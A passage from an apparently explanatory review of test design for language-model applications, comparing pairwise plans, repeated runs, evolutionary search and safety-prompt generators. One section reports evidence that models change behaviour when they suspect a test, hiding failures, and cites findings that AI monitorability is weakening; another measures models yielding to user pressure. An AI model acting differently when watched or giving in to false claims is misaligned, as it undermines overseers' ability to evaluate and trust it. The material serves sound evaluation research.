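| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 1.0 | 42% |
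| Qwen2.5 14B | 74% | 1.6 | 47% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks, because a question counts as stable only if the model gets it right in all 48 trials. A model that knew every answer but slipped at random 1 per cent of the time would get only 62 per cent of the questions right in all 48. Guerra-Solano and Li ran each setting once, so this measure can't separate the effect of the settings from ordinary variation between runs. The gaps in average accuracy are more reliable because each average covers thousands of questions, and they are small for the two larger Qwen models.

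The question format mattered more than the temperature or the way of assigning the persona. Two of the four formats ask only for the number of the chosen option, and the other two ask the model to explain its reasoning first. This is a larger change than rewording, because reasoning before answering can change how well a model solves a problem. Testers therefore have a good reason to list "answer only" and "explain first" as separate values instead of versions of one prompt.

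Guerra-Solano and Li also found that the best and worst personas changed between two settings, one stable and one unstable by their measures. This could be an interaction between persona and setting, or it could be chance, because a ranking of 41 personas with similar scores will change from one run to the next. The two settings also differed in all three respects at once. Repeating each setting a few times would show how much of the change was random. Until someone does that, a developer shouldn't choose a persona because it came first in one table.

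### Questions, wordings, judges and reruns

Messing's own study estimates how much each source of variation contributes to the uncertainty of an average score. In simplified form, with *N* questions, *V* prompt wordings, *M* judges and *R* runs of each combination, the variance of the average is

*σ*²(question)/*N* + *σ*²(wording)/*V* + *σ*²(judge)/*M* + interactions + *σ*²(rerun)/(*NVMR*).

In the formula, the random variation between runs is already divided by the number of questions, wordings and judges, which is why reruns help so little. But with a single judge, the judge's bias stays at full size no matter how many questions there are.

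In one application, three language models judged whether 141 responses to hazardous requests were safe. The choice of judge contributed 43.8 per cent of the variance of the average score. Another 16.7 per cent came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4 per cent from interactions between judge and prompt wording. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5 per cent. Rewording the judging prompt therefore changed the scores, but in different directions for different judges. In a test with only one judge, the change in that judge's scores would have looked like a general effect of the wording.

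Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs of each cost 120 times as much as one wording and one judge, and cut the error by only another 5 per cent. A tester could get part of the gain at no extra cost by dividing the 141 responses among the nine pairs of wording and judge, about 16 to each, so that the average draws equally on all three judges.

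On MMLU, which is scored with an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance, and all the effects of wording together accounted for 2.7 per cent. At the same budget, asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that of Messing's method, which added questions first and then wordings.

More data can make a misleading result look more certain. Messing simulated evaluations using 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared. With one judge, one wording and a sample of 2,000 pairs, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78 per cent of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for that particular judge and wording.

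The software around an agent can have the same effect. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, gives intervals that reflect only repeated runs of those tasks. These intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for variation between tasks and for models responding differently to different agent software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Claims about which model is better in general should allow for both, but a developer who has already chosen the agent software can ignore the uncertainty that comes from differences in software.

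These figures apply to average scores. A tester looking for a rare failure in one combination may still need to run that combination many times, even if the extra runs barely change the average.

### The system message and the user's manner

*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (An, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured how the system message interacts with the user's tone. One system message put accuracy first, and the other told the model to make the user feel satisfied and agreed with. The user's message could include any combination of four kinds of pressure: a demand for obedience, an insult to the model's competence, a promise of approval for the preferred answer, and "reality denial", an order to accept the user's description of the facts. An and colleagues tested all 32 combinations of these five two-level factors on six models with about 30,000 multiple-choice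 questions.

In one part of the study, the user also suggested a wrong answer, and another model judged whether the assistant gave in. An and colleagues report the effects as logistic regression coefficients, with the two values of each factor coded −1 and +1. If *b* is the coefficient for reality denial and *c* the coefficient for its interaction with the system message, adding reality denial multiplies the odds of giving in by e^(2(*b* − *c*)) under the accuracy message and by e^(2(*b* + *c*)) under the pleasing one. (The odds are the chance of giving in divided by the chance of not giving in.) Their coefficients imply these multipliers:

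| Model | Accuracy message | Pleasing message |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.1 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 184 | 64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 3.7 |

Reality denial makes Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max more likely to give in under the accuracy message and less likely under the pleasing one, and this interaction is statistically significant. Averaged over both messages, reality denial multiplies Gemini's odds of giving in by only 1.2, which isn't significant, so a tester who looked only at single effects would have thought it harmless. For the other four models, the effect doesn't differ significantly between the two messages.

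The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the reality-denial text contains an instruction to answer as if the user's description were correct. A model that repeats the user's wrong answer may be following that instruction. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants from the assistant.

A six-test pairwise plan would have included reality denial with each system message, but it couldn't have separated their interaction from the other effects. Sixteen of the 32 combinations, chosen as an orthogonal array of strength 4, could have separated all ten pair effects if interactions among three or more factors were small. An and colleagues had the data for every pair, but they analyzed only the four between the system message and a kind of pressure, not the six between two kinds of pressure, such as an insult and a demand for obedience.

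### Pass, fail or inconclusive

When results vary, a pass/fail rule for single answers isn't enough to decide whether a test has passed. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes running each test many times and comparing the success rate with a required minimum. If *p* is the observed success rate in *n* runs, the method calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, the Wilson interval, with the endpoints

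( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

The test passes if the whole interval is at or above the minimum and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose that an agent must succeed 85 per cent of the time and that it succeeds in 90 per cent of its runs:

| Runs | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
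| 50 | 79% to 96% | inconclusive |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | inconclusive |
| 200 | 85.1% to 93.4% | pass |

A plan fails if any test fails and passes only if every test passes. Running each of the nine tests 200 times would take 1,800 runs. Bhardwaj estimates that running 50 tests 100 times each could cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents.

To reduce the number of runs, AgentAssay can check the evidence after each one and stop early. For example, a test might have to distinguish a success rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of failing a good agent and a 10 per cent risk of passing a bad one. A running score starts at zero. Each success lowers it by 0.118, the logarithm of 0.9/0.8, and each failure raises it by 0.693, the logarithm of 0.2/0.1. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are therefore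 enough to pass, and five failures in a row are enough to fail. Each failure adds about six to the number of successes needed to pass.

Bhardwaj says that this takes 52 runs on average if the true rate is 90 per cent and 34 if it is 80 per cent, but the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases. That is still roughly half as many as a test with a fixed number of runs would need. In the experiments, early stopping saved 78 per cent of the runs, but only because the agents never failed, so every test stopped at the earliest possible point, after 22 runs. Early stopping will save fewer runs when an agent sometimes fails.

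A pass also has a narrow meaning, because AgentAssay's interval describes repeated runs of one input with one evaluator. Messing's results show how much can depend on the evaluator. Bhardwaj notes that if the evaluator is a language model, the success rate reflects both the agent's quality and the evaluator's. The minimum success rate matters too, since an agent that gives dangerous advice in 5 per cent of its runs can comfortably pass a test that requires 85 per cent.

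### What the factor list leaves out

Making more runs tests only the values already on the list. A persona in Guerra-Solano and Li's study is a phrase such as "a doctor", and each kind of pressure in An and colleagues' study is one short passage. If that passage is an insult, a different insult might have a different effect. Similarly, if a simulated novice always makes the same spelling mistakes and asks for help in the same way, a novice who writes differently might have a different effect.

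In Messing's MMLU experiment, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompt wordings. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of the answers ran on until the system cut them off. Including that one wording and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7 to 70 per cent. The finding that wording hardly matters therefore applies to the four prompts that asked for the answer in the same form.

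Testers can learn more from repeated runs by varying the wording and temperature each time. Nine runs of a test could use nine descriptions of a novice, written by different people, and nine temperatures within the range that "low" stands for. The plan still covers every pair, and the results now give some evidence about novices in general. The tester should save the exact text and temperature of each run, since one description may cause a failure that the others don't.

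Other influences aren't on the list because the tester doesn't control them. Bhardwaj mentions that a provider may update the model during a test or return a stored answer to a repeated question, and a stored answer makes the model look more consistent than it is. If the tester runs all the novice tests on Monday and all the expert tests on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like an effect of the persona. Running the tests in random order prevents this.

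Random order can't correct for an influence that is present in nearly every test and absent in normal use. A model's suspicion that someone is testing it may be such an influence.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for a test plan only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to review transcripts from a behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, a judge model connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. The post criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Testers can't correct the results without that information.

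Failures could be much harder to detect if the model suspects a test. Suppose a pair causes a failure one time in ten when the model believes the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90 per cent of runs, the failure rate under test is 1 per cent, and it takes 299 runs instead of 29 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If it always suspects a test, the failure will not appear in any number of runs.

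A pairwise plan may add to the problem, because by design it includes combinations that few real users would produce. If an odd combination makes the model suspicious and therefore careful, the tester may conclude that the combination is safe. Testers can try to include suspicion in the plan indirectly, for example with a factor whose values are realistic names and files or obvious placeholders. They can also read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare the runs with and without such remarks. The absence of remarks is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing, however. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), those tests indicate that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends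 in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

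## Coverage plans compared with other ways of choosing tests

A coverage plan treats every listed pair as equally worth testing. A tester who has some idea where the failures are, or can learn this from the first results, may find more of them with the same number of tests. Two teams have compared coverage plans with methods that use this kind of information, one on questions about photographs and the other on safety questions and assistants for drivers.

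### Four hundred combinations for each question

A model that answers questions about photographs may cope with a blurred picture or a mistyped question but fail when given both. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) changed each photograph in five ways: blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast. It also changed each question in five ways: typing errors, neighbouring keys, characters a scanner might confuse, spacing and punctuation, and capital letters. Each change had four levels of strength, giving 20 versions of the photograph and 20 of the question, or 400 combinations.

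Wan and Wang ran all 400, plus the original and the 40 single changes, for 1,500 questions on four open-weight models, which produced 2.6 million answers. With the full results, they could replay any shorter plan and count exactly what it would have missed.

The comparison uses only questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under all 40 single changes. Qwen2.5-VL had 540 such questions, of which 155 (29 per cent) were *vulnerable*, meaning that the model answered them wrongly under at least one of the 400 combinations. On average, it answered a vulnerable question wrongly under seven combinations. An average score would have hidden these questions, because only about 0.5 per cent of the answers to the combinations were wrong.

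For the pairwise plans, Wan and Wang described each combination by four factors: the type of image change, its level, the type of text change and its level. The shortest plan has 25 tests, one for each pair of types. Wan and Wang made 64 such plans from an orthogonal array with five values per factor, by letting two of the five values stand for the same level. They averaged the results of the 64 plans and compared them with three other ways of choosing 25 tests:

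- choosing combinations at random
- starting with the strongest changes
- starting with the combinations that had most often made the other three models fail, on different photographs

| Model | Vulnerable questions | Random | Pairwise | Strongest first | Learned from other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 89 of 145 | 46% | 51% | 61% | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 117 of 550 | 40% | 55% | 68% | 79% |
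| Qwen2.5-VL | 155 of 540 | 43% | 53% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL | 170 of 658 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 80% |

Each percentage is the share of vulnerable questions for which at least one of the 25 tests failed. The learned order's advantage over the strongest changes is statistically significant for every model except BLIP-2, which had the fewest questions.

The figures probably overstate slightly how well the pairwise plan performs. Light text edits often leave a short question unchanged, and when a test repeated an earlier input, the replay moved on to the strongest combination not yet tried. Some of the 25 queries in the pairwise column therefore came from the competing method.

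A developer may care more about how likely a question that passes all 25 tests is to fail somewhere else among the 400. For Qwen2.5-VL, the counts imply a chance of 19 per cent after random tests, 16 per cent after a pairwise plan, 12 per cent after the strongest changes and 7 per cent after the learned order. The chance is 29 per cent with no combined tests, so the pairwise plan removes a little under half of the risk.

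### Why the pairwise plans found less

The 25 strongest combinations and a pairwise plan both try each type of image change with each type of text change exactly once, and they differ only in the levels. The strongest combinations always use level 4, so they cover only 46 of the 121 pairs of values. A pairwise plan covers all 121, so most of its tests have to use weaker changes. Depending on how its levels were assigned, only one, two or four of its 25 tests use level 4 for both the image and the text.

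Qin and colleagues found that plans with more coverage tended to find more faults in ordinary software, but here the plan with less coverage found more failures. The two results are compatible because a scale of strength gives the tester some information about where the failures are.

Strength doesn't explain every failure. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "black" with the photograph blurred at level 1, and again with scanner errors at level 2 in the question. With both changes, it answered "brown". It answered the same question correctly under all 25 of the strongest combinations, and failed only at four of the 16 pairs of levels for blur and scanner errors. A pairwise plan tries blur with scanner errors at only one pair of levels, so it has roughly a one-in-four chance of catching the failure.

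A model can fail under a weaker change and pass under a stronger one because Wan and Wang generated each level separately. The errors in a level 4 text change may fall on different letters from those in a level 2 change, rather than adding to them. Tests with the image at level 4 and the text at level 3 caught more than half of the vulnerable Qwen2.5-VL questions that the strongest combinations had missed. A ranking based on past failures can use such patterns as well as strength. It also doesn't seem to depend on the models being closely related. LLaVA had no close relative among the other three models, but its ranking still beat the strongest changes by 11 points.

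The choice of pairwise plan also mattered. For Qwen2.5-VL, the 64 plans found between 41 and 61 per cent of the vulnerable questions. For Qwen3-VL, the best plan found 67.1 per cent, almost the same as the strongest changes (67.7 per cent), while still covering every pair. A tester can't identify the best plan in advance, but can improve the odds by choosing which level occurs most often. In these plans, one level has to occur twice as often as the others anyway, so the tester can make it the strongest one.

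### Is "blur at level 2" one value or two?

Pairwise coverage is guaranteed only for pairs of listed values, so the guarantee depends on how the tester lists the changes, as Wan and Wang point out. If type and level are separate factors, "blur at level 2" is two values. The failure with the answer "brown" then requires four values together, and a pairwise plan may miss it. If the photograph and the question are each a single factor with 20 values, one for each version, the same failure requires only two values. A pairwise plan is then certain to include the failure, but the plan has 400 tests.

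There is also a compromise, in which only the image changes are single values:

| Factors | Fewest tests | What is sure to occur |
|---|---|---|
| image type, image level, text type, text level | 25 | blur with scanner errors, each at some level |
| image change, text type, text level | 100 | blur at level 1 with scanner errors at some level |
| image change, text change | 400 | blur at level 1 with scanner errors at level 2 |

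All three plans have full pairwise coverage, so a developer who reports "100 per cent of pairs covered" without listing the factors tells readers very little about what was tested. The same choice arises with the assistant from earlier sections. A tester could treat "novice" and "makes spelling mistakes" as values of separate factors, or could list "novice who makes spelling mistakes" as a single persona. Using the combined persona gives a stronger guarantee but makes the plan longer.

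### How far the result carries

All four models are small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail in different cases. Starting with the strongest changes also requires a scale of strength, such as the one for blur, so the method can't be used for many factors in this field, including personas and tool sets.

The learned order doesn't need such a scale, but it does need past results. Collecting them from scratch would take between 327,000 and 420,000 answers from the other models, according to Wan and Wang's accounts. The learned order therefore suits a developer who already has full results for earlier models and wants to screen the next one. The developer can reuse the order but not the verdicts, which can change between models. Qwen2.5-VL answered 385 questions correctly in all 441 versions, but Qwen3-VL failed at least one version of 78 of those questions.

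Another language model, from the same Qwen family as two of the models under test, judged most of the answers. Wan and Wang checked 71 failures from questions that had failed under only one combination, where a single wrong judgment would matter most, and upheld 57. About 90 per cent of the Qwen failures happened again in a second run, but that run included only questions that had already failed somewhere, so it can't show how many of the others would have failed on another attempt. The ranking of the four methods is less sensitive to these errors than the percentages are, because every method was replayed on the same answers.

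### Evolving the tests

In these comparisons, the order of the tests was fixed before the first answer came back. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) instead uses each round of answers to choose the next round of tests. The team, from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, describes each test as a list of features, which for a navigation assistant might be a bar, Italian food, a rating of 4 and a polite tone. A language model turns the list into a request, the assistant answers, and a judge scores the answer from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

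The search uses an evolutionary method, starting with 20 random lists of features. It favours the lists that led to low scores and swaps values between them. For example, "restaurant, Italian, rating 4" and "bar, German, rating 5" might exchange cuisines to become "restaurant, German, rating 4" and "bar, Italian, rating 5". It also changes about one value per list at random, such as "restaurant" to "bakery". The assistant answers the new requests, and the search keeps the lists with the worst scores and repeats the cycle until the time runs out. It discards requests that are too similar to earlier ones. A run had about 1,000 tests.

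Sorokin and colleagues compared the search with random lists and with a four-way plan (a covering array of strength 4). For safety questions, they also compared it with ASTRAL, which tries every combination of a smaller set of features.

In *ASTRAL*, Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) combined 14 categories of unsafe content with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. They wrote three prompts for each of the 420 combinations, or 1,260 in all. Testers later used the tool on OpenAI's o3-mini before that model's release (*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, 2025). ASTRAL can also build pairwise plans, and 84 tests would cover every pair of values from different features.

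On five of seven models, ASTRAL's prompts produced more than twice as many unsafe answers as the same number of prompts from an existing dataset. It is doubtful how much of this difference is due to coverage. Ugarte and colleagues tried three versions of the tool with the same 420 combinations. On Mistral, one version found 267 failures, and another, which gave the prompt-writing model examples of each style and technique, found 368. How a prompt is written can evidently matter a great deal, even when the combination of features stays the same. All three versions also drew on prompts that had already led a model to give unsafe answers.

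### Failures found by each method

In the January study, the evolutionary search produced the highest failure rate on every model. On safety questions, its rate averaged 2.2 times that of the best competing method. ASTRAL did better than both random tests and the four-way plan on only two of the six models.

The same team published exact counts in September. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, repeated the comparison with newer models, added assistants that control a car's lights, windows and heating, and tried versions of the search that look for variety. The table gives the average number of failures in a two-hour run, averaged over the models tested on each system:

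| System | Search | Search for variety | Four-way plan | Random | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 207 | 120 | 83 | 77 | 82 |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 48 | 50 | |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 122 | 125 | |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 57 | 25 | |

The plain search is ahead on all four systems. Its lead over random tests ranges from about 1.6 times on BMW's navigation assistant to 3.6 times on the open-source car control. On a fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype, it found significantly more failures only when the prototype ran on GPT-4o. With GPT-5, the four-way plan found 36 failures, random tests found 32, and the two searches for variety found 31 and 29.

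The four-way plan did no better than random tests on three of the four systems in the table. For the safety questions, this is probably because the two methods had nearly the same coverage and neither used its results to choose later tests. The features have 14, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 values, so a complete four-way plan needs at least 14 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 1,120 tests. A run in the September study had about 900, so it would have ended before completing the plan. Meanwhile, 900 random tests almost certainly include every pair of values, since even the rarest pairs, a category with a persuasion technique, each come up once in 70 tests on average. Random tests also include about 96 per cent of the rarest triples.

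The experiment provides little evidence about short pairwise plans. For the safety questions, such a plan needs at least 70 tests and probably not many more, which is less than a tenth of a run. Nobody has reported how many failures the plan's first 70 tests would find, or how many the search finds in its first 70.

### Many failures of the same kind

A hundred failures with one cause may be less useful to a developer than ten with different causes. To measure variety, Sorokin and colleagues pooled the failures from all the methods and let a program group those with similar requests and answers. They then took equally large random samples of each method's failures and counted the share of the groups that each sample reached:

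| System | Search | Search for variety | Four-way plan | Random | ASTRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety questions | 50% | 58% | 61% | 65% | 48% |
| Navigation, open-source | 75% | 86% | 85% | 82% | |
| Navigation, BMW | 94% | 99% | 94% | 94% | |
| Car control, open-source | 47% | 50% | 28% | 54% | |

The plain search tends to find the same kinds of failure repeatedly, most clearly on the safety questions. This is expected, because it creates new tests from the earlier ones that had the worst results.

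Comparing equal samples of failures may be unfair to the search, which found many more failures and could reach more groups in total. When the January study compared all the failures each method found, the search still reached fewer groups than random tests and the four-way plan on four of the six models. Sorokin and colleagues answer that the other methods do well mainly on weaker models, where failures are easy to find. But one of the four models was DeepSeek-V3, a large cloud model, on which the search reached 79 per cent of the groups and random tests 89 per cent.

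The version that looks for variety keeps an archive of past failures and rewards tests that differ from them. It also replaces some of the least promising tests, each time picking the random candidate furthest from the archive. This version raised the share of groups on every system in the table but found 25 to 44 per cent fewer failures. The September paper concludes that the two versions' detection rates are comparable, but its own counts don't support this.

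A coverage plan has the worst figure in the table. On the open-source car control, the four-way plan found more than twice as many failures as random tests, but its failures were far less varied. The study doesn't explain this, but one possible cause is the order of the tests. Some programs list a plan's tests systematically, so the first few hundred share the same values for several features. If time runs out partway, the tests that ran will resemble one another. Shuffling the tests before running them would prevent this.

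For BMW's navigation assistant, the team also sorted the failures by hand into nine types and showed them to an engineer with seven years' experience of testing such systems. The engineer judged all nine realistic but had never seen two of them in earlier tests. In one, the assistant mistook a garbled word for part of a place's name; in the other, it told the driver which technical filter to apply. Sorokin and colleagues conclude that the search is especially good at finding uncommon failures that the other methods are likely to miss. But the search accounted for 83 per cent of the failures of the first type and 60 per cent of the second, so the other methods found both types too. Since the search found more failures overall, it would have found a large share of most types anyway.

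### What a count of failures measures

Wan and Wang knew the total number of vulnerable questions, so they could calculate the share each method found. Sorokin and colleagues could not, because nobody can run all 11,664,000 combinations of features for the navigation assistant. A count of 196 failures could therefore include nearly all the failures or only a small fraction of them.

The failure count also depends on the judge, and more so for the search than for the other methods. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers that guided the search and also helped decide which tests had failed. Its agreement with human labels was 0.79 for safety questions and 0.71 for the wording of navigation answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the judge wrongly gives low scores to harmless answers in a certain style, random tests will occasionally produce such answers. The search will produce more requests that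 lead to them because it aims for low scores, so a larger share of its failures may be false. To check this, people could label equal samples of failures from each method without knowing which method found them.

The search's failure rate also doesn't measure how often users will see failures. It reached 80 per cent on Mistral 7B in the January study because the search targeted the worst requests. Random tests give a better estimate of how often the listed combinations fail, though real users don't choose combinations evenly.

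The most important difference is in what the tester learns when no fault is found. After a pairwise plan passes, the tester can list every pair it tried and, under the conditions given earlier, rule out each one as a constant cause of failure. A search that finds nothing shows only that it found no fault in the time allowed. It may have spent most of that time on a few kinds of request that scored slightly below the rest, and may never have tried some pairs. If every answer gets a perfect score, the search has no differences in score to guide it and becomes random testing.

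That record of pairs doesn't guarantee safety. For Qwen2.5-VL, an average pairwise plan passed 47 per cent of the vulnerable questions. In each of those cases the record is accurate, but the question still fails under a combination that the plan didn't include.

### Using one method to start the other

A tester can run a pairwise plan before a search and so keep a record of the pairs tested. On the safety questions, a pairwise plan would take about 70 tests, less than a tenth of the 900 in a run. The 20 tests with the lowest scores could then replace the random lists that start the search. Twenty random lists can include at most 20 of the 70 pairs of category and persuasion technique, so a weakness that depends on one of the remaining pairs will be found only if the search happens to try that pair later. Both studies started every search from random lists, so it is still unknown how much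 a better start would help.

The tester can also run the search first and then give its tests to a program such as PICT as seeds, so that the program adds tests only for the missing pairs. However, a search produces many failed tests, and some pairs may have occurred only in those. These pairs count as covered even though no passing test has included them. It is therefore better to give the program only the tests that passed, so that the new tests try every other pair again with different accompanying values.

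Past results can also improve a coverage plan without changing what it covers. Qin and colleagues describe two ways to prioritize tests when there may not be time to run them all. Testers can reorder an existing plan, or they can take the order into account while building it. A tester with results from older models could run the riskiest of the 25 image tests first. With time for 50 tests, the tester could take the first 25 from the learned order and add a pairwise plan. The first 25 would focus on areas where earlier models failed, while the pairwise plan would give some protection if the new model has a weakness that the old ones lacked.

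A search has little to add when a tester can run every combination, as with the assistant's 81. With millions of combinations, as for the navigation assistant, even a long search will cover only a tiny fraction, so using early failures to choose later tests becomes more valuable.
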